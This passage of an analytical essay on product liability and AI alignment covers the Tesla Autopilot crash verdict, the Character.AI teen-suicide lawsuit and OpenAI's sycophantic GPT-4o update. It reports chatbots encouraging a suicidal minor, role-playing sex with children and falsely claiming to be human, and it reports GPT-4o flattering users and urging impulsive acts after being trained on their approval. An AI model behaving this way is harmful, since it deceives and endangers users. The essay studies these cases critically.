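Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee had bought a 2019 Model S because he thought its driving features would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot was on, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour away from highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

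The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through the junction into the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. A couple had got out of the Tahoe to look at the sky, according to Fortune (2025). The impact pushed the Tahoe into them, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

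The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake because McGee was overriding the set speed. Autopilot then shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert and no stated cause. Both sides accepted that it had stayed at least partly engaged, since light pressure on the accelerator does not switch it off. They disagreed about whether that pressure had disabled automatic braking.

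In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, often less than ten minutes apart. He often got round these lockouts, which Tesla calls "strikeouts", by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have locked him out again.

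### The claims and Florida's two tests

Benavides's family and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla, and Judge Bloom dismissed two of them in June 2025. One alleged a manufacturing defect, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. They argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects and that experts had not yet settled the matter. Judge Bloom called this argument "specious". She also dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides nor Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said about the car.

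Claims for defective design and failure to warn went to trial. According to Judge Bloom's order, a plaintiff in Florida can prove a design defect under the consumer expectations test, the risk-utility test or both. Florida's expectations test is much the same as California's, but its risk-utility test resembles the Third Restatement's, so the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Clune's survey put Florida among the states that limit the expectations test to simple cases, but Judge Bloom stated no such limit when she set out the two tests.

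A Florida statute also requires jurors to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. This guards against the hindsight that California allowed in *Barker*.

The order predates the trial, so it shows which tests governed the claim but not the wording the jurors received. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the verdict failed under both tests. The jurors therefore probably had both, so the verdict is not a clear victory for either one alone.

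### Three alleged design defects

Two experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, supported the plaintiffs' case on the design. The plaintiffs alleged separate defects, some more convincing than others.

The first was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could switch it on along Card Sound Road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* traces this complaint to the 2016 death of another Tesla driver, Joshua Brown. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash that year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which engineers call the operational design domain. It sent the recommendation to six companies,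 and Tesla did not respond.

The plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was geofenced so that drivers could use it only on approved roads. Tesla replied that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac had a geofence. Super Cruise also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had more reason to choose the roads carefully, whereas Tesla's system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why Tesla told drivers to keep Autosteer off certain roads and then left the choice to them.

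The second alleged defect was weak driver monitoring. The car checked for hands on the steering wheel but had no camera watching the driver's eyes. Moore suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements, which needed no new camera. Tesla answered that only four cars at the time used driver-facing cameras, and that McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. The point about McGee's hands may help the plaintiffs more than Tesla, since he satisfied the monitor while looking at the floor.

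The third was that the car detected the Tahoe but neither braked nor sounded a warning. Tesla said it had designed the braking and warning functions for vehicles ahead in the same lane. It said the detections came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not operate the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that would have stopped, and said after the trial that they never tried to name one.

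Its expert Ryan Harrington ran crash tests to support this claim. Judge Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which cars approached the back of a target in their own lane at 25 miles an hour. She thought they showed nothing about whether an ordinary consumer would expect Autopilot to avoid the side of a vehicle outside its lane at night. She allowed his night-time tests at about 60 miles an hour, even though the test cars had their equivalent of Autopilot switched off, because the parties disputed how much of McGee's Autopilot was still working.

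### What the name, the statements and the manual led drivers to expect

Tesla had told drivers different things in different places. In a commercial released before McGee bought his car, it said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one of its cars crashed during filming. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar should stop the car hitting anything dense, even an "alien spaceship", and that braking probably worked better with Autopilot on than off. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. He also said Autopilot would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so, which supports Tesla's argument that he was talking about the future.

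The name may have mattered more, because every owner saw it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading and that other companies generally used more cautious words such as "assist". Tesla's survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That is too few to show what an ordinary driver expected, but it is still many drivers to be mistaken about when they can look away from the road. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users.

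Tesla's claims in the manual were much more modest. It warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 miles an hour, and that depending on it to avoid a collision could cause death. These warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous" to Judge Bloom, though she did not rule on whether they were adequate. McGee had never read them. Under Florida law that would normally defeat a claim about the warnings, but there is an exception when the maker is to blame for the buyer not reading them. Cummings testified that the manual was hard to get to on the car's touchscreen. McGee did see messages to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but Judge Bloom regarded these as closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention injury or death.

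Tesla argued that the danger of not watching the road is obvious to anyone with a licence. Judge Bloom thought the right question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and decided that reasonable people could disagree, given the name and Tesla's claims. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's claims, but this did not matter because the test was what a reasonable person would understand. Tesla's marketing could therefore be used as evidence of what drivers in general expected, even though the misrepresentation claim had failed.

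Under this approach, none of these sources of expectation automatically overrides the others. Jurors have to decide which message an ordinary driver would have absorbed, and a maker can't count on a page in the manual to correct the impression given by the product's name.

McGee knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car. Judge Bloom compared him to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but assumes the first mate can handle the ship.

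### The driver's fault and foreseeable inattention

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, on a road he knew, and he admitted he would have stopped if he had been looking. Tesla argued that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that manufacturers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for those drivers' accidents. Florida courts do say that a manufacturer is not an insurer against every foreseeable accident and need not build the safest possible product.

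The plaintiffs replied that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Autopilot encouraged this kind. If a car steers itself well most of the time, the driver relaxes, and attention checks that are easy to pass do little to prevent that. The NTSB had told Tesla in 2017 to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, although Tesla pointed out that this finding came years after the crash. Tesla's argument on causation was stronger, because Moore accepted that people without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and Cummings that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

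Judge Bloom left causation to the jury because an injury can have more than one legal cause. Tesla's own system had recorded McGee not paying attention 23 times and kept letting him use Autopilot again, which is strong evidence that Tesla could have foreseen that he in particular would stop paying attention.

### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jurors held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives a higher total of $329 million, which apparently includes McGee's share. Subtracting the punitive damages leaves $129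 million, and 33% of that is about $42.6 million.

In August 2025 Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that the plaintiffs had distracted the jurors with Musk's predictions, other accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data, and that the jurors had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

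Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month, business groups argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected geofencing, driver-facing cameras or braking for hazards outside the lane, because few cars had them. This argument applies the test to individual components, but drivers who have never heard of geofencing may still have an expectation about whether the car will hit something.

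The attorneys general of the three states also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The cap would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to just under $130 million without affecting the finding that Tesla was liable.

### The four questions applied to Autopilot

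Autopilot probably did not act against Tesla's intent. Tesla had said in the manual that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle at that speed, and it did not brake. McGee was using Autosteer on a road the manual advised against, but Tesla had designed it to let him. Cummings thought the car had malfunctioned, because it detected the obstacles and gave no warning, and McGee also thought it had malfunctioned. But the plaintiffs lost the manufacturing claim because they had no evidence that the car departed from its intended design. A jury can still find a system defective when it stays within its documented limits, and so within its developer's intent. In a 2023 California trial over another fatal crash, jurors voted 9 to 3 that the Tesla had no manufacturing defect, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*, but that finding does not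 show that the design was safe enough.

**Did the car act against McGee's intent?** The car followed his instruction, since it went faster when he pressed the accelerator. But it defeated his purpose, because he did not want to hit anyone and had bought the features partly to avoid crashes. On Christiano's definition, this looks more like a lack of ability than misalignment.

**Was it less safe than an ordinary user could reasonably expect?** It probably was in failing to sound a warning, but probably not in failing to stop. It is doubtful that drivers could expect a car to come to a full stop from 62 miles an hour while they were pressing the accelerator. They could more reasonably expect an audible warning from a car that had detected a stop sign and the end of the road, and Tesla's name for the system and its public claims strengthen that expectation. Tesla says that consumers would not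 expect a car to do what no car could do, but most buyers know what cars can do only from what makers tell them.

**Would a feasible safer design have been worth its drawbacks?** The case for braking for obstacles outside the lane is weak because of false alarms. Geofencing was feasible but would have taken Autopilot away from attentive drivers on other roads, where Tesla says it improves safety. A longer lockout for repeated inattention is much easier to justify. Tesla's system already counted strikeouts, and the burden would have fallen mainly on drivers who kept ignoring it. Cummings thought the remedy in Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall would probably have suspended McGee from using it on the day of the crash. Nobody can show that he would then have left his phone on the floor, but a lockout could do more good than harm across all drivers even if it would not have saved Benavides.

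## Character.AI: a chatbot that behaved as designed

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters, most of them created by users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The characters Setzer talked to mostly did what the company had built them to do, so their behavior is hard to call misaligned under definitions based on the developer's intent.

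### What Setzer's mother alleged

*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) gives a detailed account of what happened that has not been tested at trial. Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, and also with a character who was supposedly a licensed therapist. Several characters engaged in sexual role-play with him, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. By early summer he was withdrawn and had quit his school basketball team. Later he paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for school snacks. A therapist who saw him five times that winter diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app and suspected social media.

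When Setzer told the Daenerys character that he was thinking of suicide, it kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. When he doubted that the plan would work, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In another exchange, he promised to keep living for the character, and it promised not to hurt itself. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he came home right now. It answered "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

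Garcia blamed the app's design as well as the messages. The characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and "Heh", and displayed the dots that normally mean a person is typing. Many insisted they were real people. Small print warned that everything the characters said was made up, but when a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked a "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to the chatbots' memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

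The company's age checks were weak. It did not ask users to confirm that they were adults, and until about July 2024 it rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up. It also rarely interrupted conversations. A filter for replies that broke the company's guidelines activated eight times while a character role-played sex with the supposed 13-year-old, but the role-play continued. Garcia alleged that when Setzer talked about suicide, the company neither offered him help nor told his parents.

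### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, so someone hurt by a service generally has to prove negligence. Character Technologies therefore argued that its app was not a product, partly because it is software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in her *Order* (2025; 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157). At that stage she had to take Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they could support a legal claim.

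The company had some good arguments. Section 402A gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines products as tangible goods, though it also includes other items that are distributed and used similarly enough. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One rejected a claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and another rejected a claim about *Dungeons & Dragons* books. A California judge had said Facebook was more like a service because it connects people.

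Garcia replied that Character Technologies distributes uniform copies of the app to millions of people through app stores, much as a manufacturer distributes goods. She could also point to cases about other apps. A Florida trial court had allowed a product claim against Lyft by a person who was hit by one of its drivers and said the app had distracted the driver. A federal court in California had examined social media platforms feature by feature and found that some of the alleged defects resembled defects in physical goods. Another Florida case concerned the dating app Grindr and its lack of age checks, but the opinion supporting Garcia's position was only a recommendation, and the case ended before any judge adopted it.

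Judge Conway adopted the distinction between an app and what it communicates, holding that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She classified the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. She classified the missing age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent material as matters of design. She reasoned that although conversations may have harmed Setzer, the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

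The distinction between design and expression is less clear for a chatbot than for Lyft's app. A character's "Uhm" is both a mannerism the company built in and a word in the output. Garcia could cite the same conversation to complain that the character encouraged her son, which attacks an expression, or that the company built no way to interrupt the character when a user mentions suicide, which attacks a design. A careful lawyer will therefore describe the harm as a missing feature wherever possible.

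Garcia's negligence claims did not depend on this distinction. Judge Conway let them proceed because, on the facts alleged, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. If a later court decides that chatbots are services, families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and few have faced the same question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* and the social media cases as one trend, in which courts look at how software is designed and how it works. A month after *Garcia*, Judge Bloom applied Florida's design tests to Autopilot, but Tesla sells that software as part of a car, so her order offers little guidance on an app that produces words. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, surveyed federal dockets and the websites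 of state attorneys general up to 25 October 2026 and found only one substantive ruling on harm from a chatbot, Judge Conway's. The families suing OpenAI may obtain more rulings, and some legislators want to settle the question by defining AI systems as products.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. The company relied on its users' right to receive what the characters wrote, not on any right of the chatbot itself. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, just as earlier courts had let a beer seller assert the rights of its customers.

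It still had to show that the characters' output was speech. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech, and the defendants compared their characters to those in games. Judge Conway answered that resemblance was not enough. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

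Judge Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express. She doubted whether the same holds when a company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to the tool to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI was more like the second example and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

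She added "at this stage" in the heading above that passage, so she had not ruled that chatbot output is unprotected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, since people plainly read a character's replies as stories and conversation, and users' interest in receiving those replies may not depend on who or what wrote them. But a court that accepted this would still have to decide whether free-speech protection shields a company from a claim about missing age checks.

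### A settlement before any trial

Judge Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present for the conversations. She allowed the other claims to proceed, including those against Google, which Garcia said had supplied technology for the app. She did not apply the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test, and she did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

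Nobody will decide those questions in this case, because the parties settled. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and that the judge closed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia permanently gave up her claims on 15 October 2026, after the required courts approved the settlement. Its terms are not on the docket.

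**No court has ruled on the merits of Garcia's claims.** Moen found no decision holding any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope". Three days before Garcia dropped the case, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection and began looking for a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

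### Whether anyone's intent was defeated

The evidence suggests the company wanted characters much like the ones Setzer met. It advertised "AIs that feel alive". Shazeer told the *Washington Post* that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form", and that a bot that acts suicidal would be useful for training a therapist. Dung judges alignment by whether the designer is happy with the goal a system has. By that measure, a character that stays affectionate and in character is aligned.

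Character Technologies surely did not intend Setzer to die, just as Tesla did not want its car to hit anyone. But if unintended harm were enough to make a system misaligned, almost every product that injures someone would be misaligned, since manufacturers rarely want their customers hurt. Christiano avoids this problem because he defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, not by how things turn out, so on his definition the death alone does not show that anything was misaligned.

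The company might defend itself more carefully by saying that it wanted characters to stay in their roles only until a user was in danger. Its guidelines and filter show that it set some limits. When a character broke those guidelines by role-playing sex with a self-declared child, it acted against the company's stated intent, even if the company enforced the guidelines poorly. There is much less evidence of what the company intended for conversations about suicide. If it had trained its model to drop the role when a user mentioned suicide and the model carried on, an engineer could reasonably call that misalignment or a bug. But if the company had never decided what should happen, there was no specific intent for the character to violate.

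Shah and colleagues' categories also depend on what the model knew. Within the story, "come home" is what a queen says to her absent king. Nobody established whether the model connected those words with Setzer's earlier talk of suicide, or whether it could still draw on that conversation. If it made no connection, their categories suggest a mistake rather than misalignment, though they wrote about far larger harms.

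Garcia argued that the defendants designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would behave this way, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She did not need to show that the company wanted any of this. Google had refused to release the founders' previous chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees had warned that people would read too much meaning into the text such a system produced. This is evidence of foresight, which matters for negligence, but definitions of misalignment based on intent mostly leave it out.

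Denying intent could also weaken the company's free-speech defence, because the less the company chose what its characters would say, the harder it is to describe their words as human expression. The two arguments conflict only in part, since the company relied on its users' free-speech rights, not its own.

It is a little less clear whether the chatbot acted against the user's intent. Setzer asked for a loving companion and got one, and in his journal he listed his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. But he had also promised to stay alive. Like the man with the restaurant, he had conflicting wishes, and he was a depressed 14-year-old. A standard based on what the user wants gives a chatbot little guidance when the user may want to die.

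Some characters ignored their users' instructions. One of Garcia's testers created a character that was never supposed to kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another of the tester's characters was never supposed to curse, but it listed swear words on request. Garcia used these examples to argue that the company's training outweighed whatever users wrote, so the company could not blame the people who created the characters. These examples show misalignment with a user better than anything in Setzer's last conversation, though they come from about two hours of testing by Garcia's side.

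### Whose expectations count when the user is a child

When a child uses an app, the "ordinary consumer" of the expectations test could be an ordinary child, parent or adult user.

A child's expectations are a poor measure of safety. Garcia alleged that Setzer, like many children his age, was not mature enough to understand that Daenerys was not real. If so, the character may have matched his expectations, and that was part of the danger. Relying instead on a child's broader expectation that an app won't hurt him would make almost any product that injures a child defective, because a child who understands few dangers will be surprised by nearly all of them. The California judges in *Harcourt* rejected the expectations test for much the same reason.

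An ordinary adult's expectations would favour the company, because an adult would know that the characters were software and might want stories with violence or despair in them. But some adults are fooled too, including a Google engineer who became convinced that the founders' earlier chatbot was sentient. It would also be odd to let a company offer an app to 12-year-olds and then judge its safety by what adults expect.

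Parents' expectations seem the best standard for a young user, because parents decide what a child may install and age ratings exist largely to help them. In her complaint, Garcia called herself an ordinary consumer who would not have realised the risks. She also wrote that parents who had heard of such products at all thought they were a kind of creative game. A parent who knows nothing about language models can still expect that an app rated for 12-year-olds won't role-play sex with a child, or continue a romance as usual after the child talks about suicide. If Garcia's account is accurate, Character.AI was less safe than a parent could reasonably expect.

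A court applying this standard might decide that parents had no settled expectations of such a new kind of app. Similarly, the California judges did not think Mallory Harcourt's assumption about what would protect her child was common enough to send to a jury. The standard also doesn't protect vulnerable adults, because it relies on parents' expectations. Judge Conway did not have to choose among these standards, and the settlement left the choice open.

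### Which safer designs were worth their cost

Garcia proposed a long list of alternative designs and said safer ones would cost little or nothing extra to produce. Several would probably not have saved her son. She suggested using the subscription fee to keep children out, but Setzer paid it. He was in love with the character, so he probably wouldn't have used reporting tools to complain about it. Parental controls work only if a parent knows they are needed.

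Garcia's proposals to make the characters less human, which included removing the word "I", expressions of emotion and personal anecdotes, have a larger drawback. She called such features unnecessary, but a companion character without them would be close to useless, and many adults enjoy the fiction knowing what it is. The Third Restatement would probably treat this as an attack on a whole category of product. Requiring a character to admit that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks would have a much smaller drawback.

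The case for keeping children out of sexual and romantic role-play is much stronger. Adults would lose only some convenience and privacy to age checks. Character Technologies raised its age rating within months of Setzer's death, and in autumn 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This suggests that the change was feasible, though a company facing lawsuits may accept losses that it would otherwise refuse.

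Interrupting the story when a user talks about suicide also seems worth the disruption. The company already had a filter that could detect and block some replies, and a message outside the story with a helpline number would leave novelists free to continue. It might not have worked on the last night, when Setzer's words were ambiguous, but it could have appeared earlier, when he discussed a plan. Whether it would have saved him is a separate question, and Garcia never had to prove that it would.

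The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability could discourage AI systems whose benefits greatly outweigh their harms, because courts cannot see all its consequences. This is a fair worry about any rule that ignores benefits, as the expectations test can. It is less persuasive against a risk-utility claim that the chatbot should have shown a helpline message, because jurors would weigh the benefits and Garcia would have had to prove under Florida law that the safer design was reasonable.

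The company's later changes may have had some effect. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. After the company added safeguards, Oberoi tried to reproduce that behaviour and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). One journalist's test is weak evidence that the app is now safe, but it fits the view that a safer version was possible.

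## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's intent is much easier to establish than Character Technologies' because OpenAI published its rules for the model and, later, two accounts of what went wrong. But the evidence of its intent conflicts, since OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, yet trained the model with rewards that encouraged it and chose to release the result.

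AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with people, praising them or endorsing their plans regardless of merit. In its second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described the April version as not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Families have since sued over deaths and delusions that they attribute to GPT-4o.

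### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI trained its updates to GPT-4o much as it had trained InstructGPT, first on good sample answers and then by rewarding the model's own replies. The reward depended on whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and on whether users liked it. The weight given to each of these signals affected how the model behaved.

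For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data is useful. But people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' scores for the rest, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The model then learns to flatter, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good and the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal.

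The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

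### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's automated pre-release tests generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users given the new version seemed to like it. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI had tested several candidates this way, and one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

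OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the Times report, says instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes a milder line from the same report, that the team said HH "felt off". Staff did give a warning, but it is unclear how specific it was.

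OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because users had liked it in A/B tests. It later called this decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to start testing for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results are good.

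### Reward, specification and release

**Whether the model acted against OpenAI's intent depends on whether that intent is judged by the company's aims or by its training rewards.** OpenAI used ratings because it thought they would show which replies were helpful, and it did not set out to reward flattery. If the rewards express its intent, however, the model did what OpenAI wanted, since the company chose the signals and their weights, and flattering replies presumably scored well. But this reading makes almost any behaviour learned in training count as intended.

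If the Model Spec expresses OpenAI's intent, the model was misaligned. OpenAI had published a new version of the Spec on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and acknowledges that the Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. A news article copied on techyes says that, under these guidelines, OpenAI wanted the model to give honest feedback instead of empty praise and to act more like a thoughtful colleague than a people pleaser. The April update clearly fell short of that.

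The decision to release the model is the hardest evidence to interpret. OpenAI chose it over the existing model after hearing from both users and testers. But it apparently chose HH as the version users found most helpful, not as the most flattering one. Christiano's system bought apples on the mistaken assumption that H wanted them, and OpenAI may have made a similar mistake about its own product. This defence is weaker if The Decoder is right that the team had already called the model sycophantic. It is weaker still if the company mainly wanted people to return. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success for ChatGPT, and by those measures HH was what OpenAI wanted.

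Another problem with judging intent by the release is that the same flattering reply would have matched OpenAI's intent on Friday, when the company was content with the model, and violated it on Sunday, when the company was dismayed by it. Dung's test has the same problem, because it depends on whether the designer is happy with the system's goal.

The Spec is probably the best measure of whether the model was misaligned. OpenAI lists consistency with the Spec among the things it rewards and tests for, so its rewards and tests were partly attempts to carry out the Spec. But a good specification should not excuse a company from responsibility. OpenAI made a mistake when it decided to release a model that did not follow its rules.

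### Whether people prefer flattery

OpenAI's A/B test compared two whole models, so users may have preferred HH for its fresher information or better memory rather than its flattery. Later experiments come closer to isolating flattery by giving the same model different hidden instructions. Their results depend heavily on what researchers compare the flattering version with.

Users prefer a flattering model to a disapproving one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o told to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. However, a model told to condemn whatever the user did is not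 honest either. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

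Making a model more flattering than it already is does not seem to make it more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the flattering versions scored no better with users than the ordinary model. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, against 4.47 for the most flattering version, and people found it less satisfying. Its tone may have lowered its ratings, because the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most flattering one.

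In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people rated a model made more flattering by instructions to be more supportive as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Together, the experiments suggest that people dislike contradiction and coldness more than they want extra praise. If so, OpenAI may have misread its own A/B test. Users may have liked HH despite the flattery, or may have enjoyed it for the short time the trial lasted.

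### What flattery does to people's judgement

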